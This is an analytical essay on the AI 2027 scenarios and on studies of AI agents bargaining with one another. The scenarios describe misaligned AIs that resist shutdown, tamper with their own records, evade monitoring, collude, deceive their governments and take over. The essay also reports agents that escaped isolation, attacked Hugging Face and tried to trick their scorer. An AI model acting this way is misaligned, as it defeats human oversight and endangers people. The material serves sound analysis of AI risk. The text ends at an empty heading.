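*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and has two endings. In both, an American and a Chinese AI settle their rivalry by designing a third AI called Consensus-1. Scott Alexander, the second author, also wrote about paperclips and thumbtacks, so the scenario reuses his idea and does not confirm it independently. A follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), changes some of the assumptions and ends with a three-way deal. Its author, who signs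 as Steven, wrote it during a research training programme, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland helped him choose the events. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind both scenarios, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

The AI Futures Project describes *AI 2027* on the scenario's website as one of many possible futures and says its goal is predictive accuracy. The group reached the first ending, in which the AI race continues, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. It wrote the second, in which the leading company slows down, because it also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. The race ending is therefore probably the better guide to what the group expected.

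### A merger behind a peace treaty

In the race ending, Agent-4, an AI at the leading American company, OpenBrain, is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. It builds a more capable successor, Agent-5, to protect its own interests. China's leading AI, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned. In 2028 it recognizes what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same if it could. The two AIs have somewhat different goals, but they agree to support each other against the humans.

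Each AI then warns its own country's military about the other country's weapons. By the end of 2028, AI-directed factories are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the two governments agree to end the arms race. The AIs propose replacing themselves with a single successor, Consensus-1, that would work for the success of both America and China. They design it together, and international monitors watch as each country replaces the chips that run its old AI.

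The treaty is a sham, but the two AIs did compromise. Neither wanted to fight the other, so Consensus-1 serves a mixture of their goals. The monitors can confirm that the old chips are gone, but they cannot tell whose goals the new AI has. Consensus-1 has no rival, so it can wait. In mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to its expansion, it kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

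This is very close to the merger Dai proposed in 2008, except that nobody mentions the weights. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note that the Chinese AI's goals also count in the world Consensus-1 builds, but that they left out the details because these did not seem important. The humans in the story die whatever the weights are, but the two AIs would have bargained mainly over them, and a badly designed weighted sum could have left one AI with nothing.

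### A treaty between the AIs

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and develops a series of safer AIs. The last of these, Safer-4, has the goals its developers wanted. Meanwhile, the US government has sold OpenBrain most of its American competitors' computing power, giving it five times as much as DeepCent.

In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4 and admits that it does not care about China and wants to keep accumulating power, computing resources and certain kinds of information. Because Safer-4 and its American partners are stronger, the two AIs agree that Safer-4 will get the rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 will get the rest. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not give percentages, saying only that the AIs choose the exact split by a process closer to a game-theoretic calculation than to an ordinary negotiation.

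DeepCent-2 agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few extra per cent of the resources. It accepts so little for a concession that matters a great deal to the other side because it hardly cares what happens on Earth. The coup follows in about 2030.

In this ending, Consensus-1's first duty is instead to enforce a treaty, and no later order or retraining may override this. The public version of the treaty is a decoy that gives both countries nearly everything they want, while Consensus-1 secretly enforces the AIs' own deal. DeepCent-2 tells its government only about the decoy, but Safer-4 reports the whole discussion to the White House.

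This deal is a division with an enforcer, although the two AIs also give most of their chips to that enforcer, Consensus-1. It avoids the problem with weighted sums because Consensus-1 only has to keep each party within its share and does not have to decide which party would do more good with an extra galaxy.

### Changing the chips while both sides watch

An appendix to *AI 2027* explains how such a deal could work without trust. The successor AI could either pursue a compromise between the parties' interests or always obey their treaty. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider both kinds impossible today, but they think either would be easy to build once somebody had solved technical alignment, the problem of giving a superintelligence the goals its designers choose. Designers who can make an AI follow a company's written rules could also make it follow a treaty.

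The harder task is to replace the old AIs. Each side installs new chips that can run only Consensus-1, and each watches the other do the same. If one side breaks the deal when 30 per cent of its chips are new, it has to fight that 30 per cent as well as all of its rival's chips. It could hide some data centres, but once most of its chips were running Consensus-1, Consensus-1 would use them to search for the hidden centres.

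This protection depends on how equal the two sides are. The next table assumes that fighting strength is proportional to computing power and that the weaker side has 100 units of computing power.

| Share of chips replaced | Equal sides: the defector's strength | Equal sides: strength against it | Defector five times as strong: its strength | Strength against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
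| 30% | 70 | 130 | 350 | 250 |
| 40% | 60 | 140 | 300 | 300 |
| 60% | 40 | 160 | 200 | 400 |

If the two sides have equal computing power, a defector is at a disadvantage as soon as the chip replacement begins. But a side with five times its rival's computing power, as OpenBrain has, could break the deal and still have the advantage until it had replaced 40 per cent of its chips. The weaker side should therefore insist that the stronger one start first. In the slowdown ending, the two countries replace their chips gradually and finish at about the same time. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that the countries can replace the most important chips early, so that even an early betrayal would seriously harm the side that broke the deal.

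### Would such unequal AIs cooperate?

In *AI 2027 Response*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, Gatlen calls the cooperation in the race ending implausible, mainly because of doubts about carrying out the deal. Gatlen mostly accepts the motive for it, because even a much weaker Chinese AI could do serious harm, for example by getting China to threaten American laboratories or bomb data centres. Gatlen puts the chance that DeepCent has enough influence to make a deal worthwhile, if negotiating cost nothing, at 69.9 per cent, though this and the reply's other figures are intuitive guesses.

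If Agent-5 is far more capable than its partner, the partner cannot tell whether their joint design contains a trick. The partner may then demand so much compensation for this risk that Agent-5 refuses the deal. Gatlen compares this to the market for lemons, in which buyers who cannot recognize a bad used car will not pay the full price for a good one.

The objection fits the race ending well. DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman in early 2028, while by mid-2028 Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field, and its copies have lived through the equivalent of a century in six months. Kokotajlo and colleagues have the two AIs design Consensus-1 together but do not explain how the weaker one could check the stronger one's work. The gap is smaller in the slowdown ending. In February 2028, the American AI makes research 200 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the Chinese AI makes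 it 150 times as fast.

Gatlen also doubts that the AIs could combine their values, because an AI's values are mixed up with the rest of its network. The reply gives a 90.1 per cent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract its own values and transplant them with over 99 per cent accuracy. This is a much bigger problem for the merger in the race ending than for the treaty in the slowdown ending, because the treaty's enforcer needs to understand who owns what, which is simpler than understanding everything its makers care about.

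Both kinds of deal require the AIs to build a successor that reliably does what they intend. Gatlen doubts that Agent-4 could do this even for itself. In the race ending, Agent-4 takes about a month to make Agent-5 serve its interests. Gatlen gives it a 7.4 per cent chance of succeeding in that time and a 21.3 per cent chance of believing that it had succeeded. An AI that doubted it could succeed might secretly delay its own replacement. In the appendix, too, every such deal depends on solving alignment, so the disagreement is about how quickly a superhuman AI could solve it.

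Long negotiations could also make humans suspicious or give a more capable AI time to appear. This worry is less convincing, because Agent-5 thinks about 200 times as fast as a person and roughly a year passes between the first agreement and the merger.

The reply also leaves out Agent-5's caution. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note that it cares much more about reliability than speed. If it started colonizing space a few years later, it would lose only a tiny part of what it could eventually reach, whereas a risky move might let humans stop it for good while they still have nuclear weapons. An AI that thinks like this would give a weaker rival something in return for staying quiet. This explains why Agent-5 would offer a deal, but DeepCent-2 would still have to decide whether to believe the offer.

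Gatlen suggests a lottery instead. Suppose a contest has a 50 per cent chance of destroying both AIs, a 40 per cent chance of leaving Agent-5 in control, and a 10 per cent chance of leaving DeepCent in control. The AIs could double their chances by agreeing to delete one of them at random, with Agent-5 surviving 80 per cent of the time and DeepCent 20 per cent. Both could accept any lottery that gave Agent-5 between 40 and 90 per cent. The Nash solution would be 65–35, which gives each AI half of the 50 percentage points saved by not fighting, so DeepCent might hold out for more than 20. Gatlen admits that the lottery has its own commitment problem, since each AI must be sure that the loser will be deleted, and there is no stronger third party to enforce this.

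Another review, *Thoughts on AI 2027* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), readily accepts the merger. It refers in passing to a single superintelligence that has fused with the other AIs, and doubts only that it would need a biological weapon to get rid of people. The review rates the race ending as far more realistic than the slowdown, and objects that Agent-4 would have foreseen the danger of a shutdown and escaped from its data centre beforehand.

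### An alliance held together by need

The 2026 scenario explores what Agent-4 might do if it resisted a shutdown. It also assumes a closer race, in which two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind OpenBrain.

In one scenario, set in September 2027, Agent-4 expects its developers to discover that it is misaligned. It could copy itself out of the company, but it would then have little computing power, no alibi if caught and no powerful ally. It decides instead to let Chinese hackers steal it. At DeepCent, an AI called Deep-1 already handles security, writes training code and chooses which experiments to run. Deep-1 starts a few copies of Agent-4, evades DeepCent's monitoring and talks to them. The two AIs agree to work together to take over the world and share what they gain.

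Deep-1 and Agent-4 form an alliance rather than merging, because each AI keeps its own goals and expects its own share. Steven nevertheless compares the arrangement to a corporate merger, and hundreds of thousands of copies of the two AIs work side by side throughout DeepCent's operations. Deep-1 contributes computing power and its position inside the company, and Agent-4 contributes research insights that make Deep-1 much more capable.

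Each AI would do best to cooperate until it no longer needed the other, then seize power alone. The alliance holds because neither is ever strong enough to do that. Without an ally, each would probably end up powerless compared with the United States.

Such dependence can end quickly. Within weeks, DeepCent's AI, now renamed Deep-2, is nearly as capable as Agent-4, and the company suspends all its copies of Agent-4 as a precaution. By then Deep-2 has received most of what Agent-4 had to offer, and it might have done better to let the suspended copies stay off. But Agent-4 has already hidden copies of itself around the world. In November it publishes its parameters online and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India, Iran, Pakistan and Brazil, start using it. Agent-4 gains influence over their weapons, which makes it worth having as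 an ally again.

Two of the American companies, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, also merge in October. NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40 per cent of the enlarged Elaris Labs, and NeuroMorph's chief executive becomes its president. The company keeps Elaris's Elara-3 as its only main AI and does not build a successor that combines it with NeuroMorph's AI, which gets no say in the new company.

### Three quarters of space for a 10 per cent chance

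By late November, Agent-4 and Deep-2 control many conventional weapons and are helping terrorist groups make biological ones, but they have not broken into any country's nuclear command system. They put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, and much of that depends on turning humans against each other. Waiting would make things worse for them, because the United States has far more computing power and will soon improve Elara-3 well beyond either of them.

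On 4 December, Iranian drones attack an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. The United States retaliates only against Iran's drones. Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude that they probably cannot provoke a war large enough to cripple humanity's defences, so they propose a settlement to Elara-3. Elara-3 could do as it likes with Earth. Deep-2 would get 50 per cent of space, Agent-4 25 per cent, and Elara-3 the other 25 per cent on behalf of the United States and its allies.

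The weaker side gets three quarters of space here, whereas the stronger side got most of it in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending. Suppose that space is a single prize worth 1 and that the American side has a 0.9 chance of winning a war for it. By the usual bargaining-range formula, that side will accept 0.25 only if it values avoiding the war at 0.65 or more. If the two AIs' chance of winning has fallen to 5 per cent since November, the figure rises to 0.70.

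Those figures are minimums, because they are calculated as if Agent-4 and Deep-2 took everything the two sides gain by not fighting. If these AIs would lose nothing by fighting, the Nash solution gives them 0.75 only when the American side would lose 1.3 by fighting. War would then be worth 0.9 − 1.3 = −0.4 to that side, which is worse than peacefully surrendering all of space.

Steven knows that the split looks generous, and he has the two AIs ask for more than their strength would justify. He explains that Elara-3 agrees because it wants to avoid the deaths and destruction of a war. Like the humans it represents, it also dislikes risk, and would rather have a small share of the universe for certain than risk losing everything.

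Dislike of risk would have to be extreme to explain the split by itself. A quarter of space would need to be worth at least 90 per cent as much to Elara-3 as all of it. With the square-root utility used earlier, a quarter would be worth only half as much. People might still value space this way, since nobody alive could use even one galaxy.

The deal is easier to explain because the two AIs are indifferent to Earth. The American side keeps the whole planet, which the single-prize model leaves out. The table shows how much this matters if the American side would get both Earth and space if it won a war and neither if it lost. War is then worth 0.90 to the American side, before subtracting the harm it does.

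| Part of total value that the American side places on Earth | Value of the deal to it | Harm that war must do for the deal to be as good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Half | 0.625 | 0.275 |
| Four fifths | 0.85 | 0.05 |

If Earth accounted for about 87 per cent of what the American side cared about, that side would accept the deal even if war did no harm. So the 50–25–25 split is believable if Elara-3 cares mainly about the people alive now, but much less believable if it wants as much of the universe as possible for their descendants.

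Elara-3 may have offered more than it needed to. Agent-4 and Deep-2 care less about risk than most people do, and their position is getting weaker, so they can credibly threaten to fight now if the alternative is to get nothing. But a party with a 10 per cent chance of winning should accept any share above 10 per cent, so an offer of 20 per cent might have been enough. The deal also rewards the two AIs for preparing a disaster, since Agent-4 spread itself across the world partly to improve its bargaining position.

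A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that to get such good terms, the two AIs must prove to Elara-3 that they have the weapons they claim, but they also want to keep those weapons hidden. The Japanese faced the same conflict in 1904. In the scenario, the AIs' message confirms what Elara-3 already suspects, which makes their claims easier to believe but doesn't show how much damage the weapons could do.

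### Why Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4

Steven explains in a note that the split is 2:1 because Deep-2 has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese leadership, which is much more powerful than any government that uses Agent-4.

These advantages would not give Deep-2 a larger share if each AI would get nothing without the other. The Nash solution would then split the gains equally, whatever the partners' sizes, and each would take 37.5 per cent of space. For Deep-2 to get 50 per cent and Agent-4 25, Deep-2's best alternative to the partnership must be worth 25 percentage points more than Agent-4's. For example, Deep-2 might be able to get 35 per cent from a separate deal with Elara-3, while Agent-4 could get only 10. That is plausible because Deep-2 has influence with a nuclear power, but it would also mean that Deep-2 needs Agent-4 less than Agent-4 needs Deep-2.

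Elara-3 could have used this difference to break up the alliance, as any party can try to do when there are three. If it had offered Deep-2 55 per cent of space to abandon Agent-4 and kept the other 45 per cent, both Elara-3 and Deep-2 would have gained. Nobody tries this in the scenario, possibly because Agent-4 would still have its biological weapons and nothing left to lose.

### A year without an enforcer

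The parties again plan to design Consensus-1 together and have it enforce both a public arms control treaty and their secret division of space. But Consensus-1 must run on most of the world's AI chips, and the parties expect to need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. Until then, either side might suddenly become much stronger. Elara-3 could become superintelligent and easily defeat the others, or, less probably, Agent-4 and Deep-2 could obtain decisive weapons.

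The parties deal with this by making rapid progress physically difficult. They shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a new AI. Intelligence agencies try to keep undeclared computing power below 5 per cent of the total, and the United States uses mass surveillance to stop Agent-4 from adding to its biological weapons. An appendix to *AI 2027* had already described switching off chips as the easiest measure to verify, but extremely costly. It estimated that hidden computers with 5 per cent of the previous capacity could do AI research only about 5 per cent as fast, which would be tolerable for a short time but would eventually favour the side better at hiding them.

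The economy suffers badly, and some people want to abandon the treaty. The first new chips arrive in the spring of 2028, and by the end of the year Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. Even then, the three AIs are only fairly sure that it will keep to their secret agreement. It does, and Elara-3 later helps overthrow the Chinese government, which Deep-2 had betrayed.

Steven compares Consensus-1 to a government that people accept so that their neighbours cannot rob them. The AIs can trust it because they designed it. Most national leaders trust it wrongly, because they think the treaty covers much less than it does, are far less intelligent than the AIs deceiving them, and see few alternatives to war. The reader who pointed out the problem with the hidden weapons also thought other countries would be suspicious of the terms and wonder why the United States was giving up its advantage.

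An earlier part of the story makes the successful design of Consensus-1 harder to believe. In October, the US government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 examine each other for a week, with access to each other's memories and records. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, and human experts cannot reach a clear verdict. Two months later, Elara-3 must make sure that Agent-4 and Deep-2 hide nothing in a joint design. This may be easier, because the system is new and Elara-3 only has to convince itself, not human experts, but Agent-4 has already shown that it can mislead inspectors.

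### The authors' own doubts

Steven says in a note that the deal could have collapsed, in which case Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have attempted a takeover and a world war would have followed. He finds both outcomes plausible and cannot say which is more likely. He chose the one where the deal holds largely because it was easier to model. He adds that the measures for checking computers work in the story only because people had invested in them beforehand.

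Kokotajlo is more sceptical of the scenario. The upheaval and the treaty seem to him a little too fast and too optimistic, although he says similar things happen quite often in the role-playing exercises his group runs. Those exercises are weak evidence that AIs would make such a deal, because people play the AIs. Kokotajlo suggests that the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or that a third world war might have broken out.

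Both scenarios end with a Consensus-1, which surprised Steven. He first tried an ending without it, and then one in which it protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He does not know whether the shared ending reflects something real about how rival AIs would behave or only a lack of imagination, and he admits that he took the idea from *AI 2027*.

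## AI agents of 2025 and 2026 in bargaining and group tests

The deals in those scenarios are fictional, but researchers have watched real language models bargain, form alliances and break promises. Two rival AIs would have to reach an agreement and keep it, and they might also have to organize themselves without human instruction. A model can be good at one of these and bad at another, so it helps to look at them separately.

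*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* divides failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents want the same result but fail to achieve it, like two drivers who swerve to the same side while trying to avoid each other. In conflict, agents fail to cooperate because their goals differ, as in a war between the paperclip and thumbtack AIs. Collusion is cooperation that outsiders have reason to fear, such as pricing programs keeping prices high. A merger that prevented a war between two AIs could still be collusion against everyone else.

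### Bargaining over a house

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house, with the same model playing both buyer and seller. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, but neither knew the other's limit. People who did the same task typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. In 100 negotiations per model, two of the models had a median price of $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire gain. The other two had medians of $226,300 and $228,500.

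The researchers then made one side stronger, by giving it a good alternative to the deal and little time pressure, or weaker, by giving it a poor alternative and a lot of time pressure. This should change the price. For example, if the seller had another offer of $229,000, the bargaining range would shrink to $229,000–$235,000 and the Nash solution would rise from $230,000 to $232,000. The table shows the median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the models also had information about the house and its neighbourhood.

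| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

A strong seller should get more than a weak one, and a strong buyer should pay less than a weak one. Of the eight comparisons in the table, only the one for GPT-4.1-mini's buyers fits this pattern. Five show no difference, and two go the other way, including the one for o4-mini's sellers, who did $8,700 better when they were weak.

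So these agreements did not reflect relative strength. But all four models were cheap even by 2025 standards, and the leading models of 2026 may do better. Shah and colleagues report that better models did not negotiate better, but four small models from one company are too few to establish a trend.

The house test also concerns outside offers and deadlines rather than the odds of winning a fight. No published study appears to have told models their chances of winning a conflict and then varied those chances, so the main assumption of the 60–40 argument remains untested on real systems. A simple experiment could test it. If each side would lose 0.05 of the value at stake by going to war, a party with a 60 per cent chance of winning should settle for a share between 0.55 and 0.65, and one with an 80 per cent chance for a share between 0.75 and 0.85. These ranges do not overlap, so a model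 that accepted the same share in both cases would have misjudged at least one of them.

Bargaining skill can also affect the terms. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which held about 120,000 negotiations with each other. Warmth, dominance and planning affected how well the agents did. Nash's solution assumes that both parties bargain equally well, so an AI with better instructions might get a larger share than its strength alone would get it.

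### Offers of peace

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) tested more recent models from many developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. In each match, two models fought a war on a small map, and each could see only the areas near its own units and buildings. A model could win with tanks or a nuclear weapon. It could also propose peace or a ceasefire, or issue an ultimatum demanding the other side's surrender. Across 54 matches, the models accepted 1 of 14 peace offers, 3 of 46 ceasefires and 3 of 59 ultimatums.

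The scoring explains much of this apparent recklessness. A win was worth 3 points, a defeat nothing, and peace 1 point to each player. A player should therefore prefer peace only if its chance of winning was below one third. Both players should prefer peace only if they expected mutual destruction more than a third of the time. Usually at least one player had no reason to prefer peace, so the refusals are poor evidence that the models bargain badly.

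The rejected ultimatums are harder to explain. Surrendering earned half a point, so a player with less than a one in six chance of winning should have accepted the ultimatum. But each side's stock of uranium was secret, so a player close to defeat may not have known how close it was. Ricci's sample is small and uneven, and the instructions presented peace only as a way to force a draw.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) describes a game in which each agent chooses every round whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. The payoffs have the same order as in the disarmament game, so each agent does best by attacking a passive opponent, but all prefer peace to a mutual attack. Chupilkin ran 80 games of each version, using four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

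| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown number of rounds | 81.3% |
| Two agents that can send each other messages | 42.5% |
| Two agents that know there are ten rounds | 100% |

Non-binding messages cut the number of wars by about a third. When both agents knew which round was last, each could expect the other to attack in that round, and so had a reason to attack one round earlier. The same reasoning applied to every earlier round, back to the first. Disarmament and mergers resemble a last round because a side that cheats may never be punished.

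The result for three agents is weaker evidence about alliances. A third agent adds another that can start a war, so some increase in war would be likely even if no agent reasoned differently. The three also could not communicate, so no two could agree to act against the third.

### Two against one

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) tested whether three parties could find a deal that left nobody worse off. Copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represented three groups. One representative requested a plan, another chose the only offer, and all three voted on it. If anyone voted no, each group received a fixed fallback payoff (its reservation value).

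Two of the four plans would have benefited all three groups, so a proposer choosing at random would have picked one of them half the time. The model did so in only 6 of 60 games, even when reminded that the offer needed three yes votes. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, the number of beneficial agreements rose to 31 in 60 games.

These failures all came from the proposals rather than the voting. Across both versions, the voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and in the other 83 cases the representative whose group would lose voted no. The model could recognize a deal that was bad for its own side, but it often failed to propose a deal that the others could accept. Two AIs might likewise miss a deal that both would accept because neither proposes it.

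Ali also describes an earlier study in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played similar games under different voting rules. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, every one of them at the expense of one group. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. The staple AI faced the same problem as the losing group when any two of three rivals could win together. A veto protects the third party, but in a real conflict that party has one only if it is strong enough to make the others regret ignoring it.

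### Keeping promises

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which four players with secret objectives competed for territory on a map. They could negotiate in private, exchange troops and promise not to attack, but nothing enforced their promises. The AI players came from a pool of six models made by Google, OpenAI and xAI, so models from rival companies often had to deal with each other.

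The agents reached a deal in 94.0 per cent of their negotiations and kept 70.2 per cent of the resulting agreements. Human players kept 65.4 per cent of theirs, but the difference could be due to chance. In about a fifth of negotiations, the agents' private reasoning indicated that they had sent a deceptive message.

The paperclip and thumbtack AIs could not make a deal if the paperclip AI were only 70 per cent likely to keep its promise. If a broken promise left the thumbtack AI with nothing, it would need a promised share of at least 0.35/0.7 = 0.50, which is more than the paperclip AI would concede. A deal becomes possible only if the paperclip AI is at least 78 per cent likely to keep its promise.

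In the game, however, agents did better with unreliable partners than with none. They won 22.2 per cent of games normally and 12.3 per cent when they could not negotiate. Telling them to deceive when necessary raised their win rate to 32.7 per cent. Agents given this instruction sent deceptive messages in 83 per cent of negotiations but still kept 62 per cent of their agreements, presumably because doing so often suited them. Agents told to deal with only one opponent kept more of their promises (77.0 per cent) but did not win more often.

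Only one player could win this game, so every alliance had to end. AIs that could divide the prize permanently would have less reason to betray each other. O'Neill and colleagues did not measure whether stronger players got better terms.

Promises were less reliable in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers compete for Europe, negotiate in private and then move at the same time. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tracked the promises of four models from different developers, each of which played France in eight games. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises, 35.2 per cent, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 broke the largest, 51.2 per cent.

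| What the model promised | Range of promises broken across the four models |
|---|---|
| Neutrality | 10–30% |
| Defence, including non-aggression pacts | 19–49% |
| A joint attack | 60–78% |
| Support for another player's units | 66–76% |

The models mostly kept promises that required them to do nothing and broke those that required them to help. Some of the broken promises may have been mistakes, since the models often wrote invalid orders for supporting another player. Another language model judged which statements were promises and whether the player had kept them. Duffy and colleagues tested several versions of this judge on 50 messages, and the versions agreed 84 per cent of the time.

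Relations with other players usually worsened as a model gained territory. This fits balance-of-power theory, but winning models also came to see everyone else as an enemy, so the other players may have been reacting to hostility as well as strength. The study measured attitudes and did not test whether the terms of alliances depended on the players' strength.

Negotiation may also have held back OpenAI's o3. It and Kimi K2 had almost equal scores when players could negotiate, but o3 did clearly better when they could not. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory. However, France's opponents were mostly small, weak models, and a capable rival might have exploited that reluctance.

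### Sharing a resource

Some tests replace war with the risk of depleting a shared resource. In one widely used game, five agents draw on a renewable resource for 12 months and decide each month how much to take. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) ran this game with four copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and one of DeepSeek-V3, a more capable Chinese model. DeepSeek-V3 proposed a sustainable plan and continued to act responsibly, but the other four took so much in the first harvest that the resource collapsed.

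The same study also tested a reversed game, in which the agents had to remove shared rubbish. Most models had failed to preserve the useful resource in the original game, but all but two kept cooperating to remove the rubbish for the full 12 months. A model's record in one game is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat a rival in another.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and capable models sometimes failed to coordinate even though they would have lost nothing by doing so. Such failures are miscoordination, whereas taking too much from a shared resource is closer to conflict, because each agent wants more for itself.

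### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents organized themselves on a much larger scale without anyone asking them to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to investigate. METR's report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on computer-security tasks and meant to keep them isolated from each other, but some found a way to communicate and set up a shared message board. About 1,200 agents used it between 8 and 13 July to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

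Faults in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. The agents looked for a general way to trick the automatic scorer into passing them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly took part in the attack. Agents recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. According to METR, they joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

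The agents divided up the work and invented their own rules. One acted as a coordinator and gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others agreed on ways to reserve shared equipment and veto each other's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages so that others could check who had sent them.

The rules often failed. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. Another found that someone had changed its work after it had asked everyone not to. The agents coordinated poorly in these cases, but their larger effort was still a kind of collusion, since they were cooperating against their testers' wishes.

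Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The agents recruiting volunteers looked for those that had less to lose, because they were running out of time or believed they had already spoiled their chances. One agent that had proposed a risky experiment dropped its own version just before finishing because it judged that the danger to its task outweighed the benefit.

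METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 detailed transcripts, and these agents were often unreliable. The records were also missing a small part of the activity. The main numbers are probably about right, but the motives of the agents they studied are less certain because METR inferred them from written reasoning.

### Why agents from one developer are not rivals

The incident shows that AI agents can find each other, communicate and organize hundreds of participants within days. Rivals would need these abilities too. But the agents on the message board did not have to settle how much each side gets, which is the hardest part of a bargain between rivals. A trick that fooled the scorer for one agent could have worked for the others, so an agent that found one lost nothing by sharing it. By contrast, if the paperclip AI gives its rival a galaxy, it has one less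 for itself.

METR did find a few trades. In one, two agents agreed to look after each other's work in case either crashed. Both wanted the work to survive, and neither had to give up anything it valued. They also had little to gain by betraying each other, so their loyalty is weak evidence of whether an AI would keep a promise when breaking it would win a war.

The agents also came from one developer, and similar training may have given them the same inclination to help. Agent-4 and Deep-1, the allies in the 2026 scenario, did not have this in common. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) provides some evidence that models favour others from their own developer. In the study, 49 models played 999 games, each with seven players under false names who made private agreements and voted each other out. The eliminated players then chose a winner from the finalists. When the two finalists came from different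 developers, models from a finalist's own developer were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for it than other models were.

The preference was strongest for OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points. For Anthropic's it was 3.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Since the players did not see each other's real names, they may have liked arguments or a style similar to their own. Whatever its cause, the preference would make cooperation easier among agents from one company than between rivals. A better test would put agents from two developers on the same message board and give them goals that could not both be met, so that any agent that shared a discovery would be helping an opponent.

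## Humans in the bargain or outside it

Two AIs that make peace with each other still have to decide what happens to people. The economist Robin Hanson hopes that law will protect humans. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares living among very capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they mostly want low prices and neighbours who will not rob them. If robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with people, Hanson expects humans to live comfortably on their savings in a very rich world.

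One reader objected that engineers who could make robots obey the law could presumably give them other good values too. So Hanson's plan is easier than alignment only if the robots have their own reasons to obey the law.

Dai replied in 2019 that AIs able to merge would have no such reasons. Their joint successor would have no rivals to settle disputes with, so it would not need courts or property rights, and laws that had fallen out of use would not protect people. He thinks that if AIs are likely to be able to merge, working to preserve today's legal institutions for their era would probably be futile.

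### Would AIs still need laws?

A commenter supported Dai with examples from colonial history. European powers fought each other constantly, yet divided much of Africa, Asia and South America among themselves more or less peacefully. A Native American leader who expected European treaties and rivalries to protect his people would have been disastrously wrong. This comparison damages Hanson's argument even if AIs never merge, because the Europeans had laws and treaties among themselves. In a later discussion, another commenter added that Cortés and Pizarro made their conquests while fighting other Spaniards, so AIs might not need to cooperate much to defeat humans.

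Someone else doubted that AIs would break so sharply with the past, and expected them to gradually continue the growth in cooperation seen among people over several centuries. Cooperation is also vulnerable to cheats, since organisms that take its benefits without contributing can do better than those that contribute. Dai answered that he meant cooperation with some way of making it mutual. AI designers can also search a much wider range of minds than evolution did, and they will favour minds that coordinate well because coordination is a competitive advantage.

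The two views differ mainly about timing. If AIs improved slowly, they would need human courts for longer, but they could still eventually manage without them.

AIs might even need law more than people do, because a program that breaks a promise can copy itself to another country, while a person has a body that is hard to hide from the government. But AIs could set up courts to deal with this problem and still refuse to hear human claims.

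### Why rival AIs might leave human property alone

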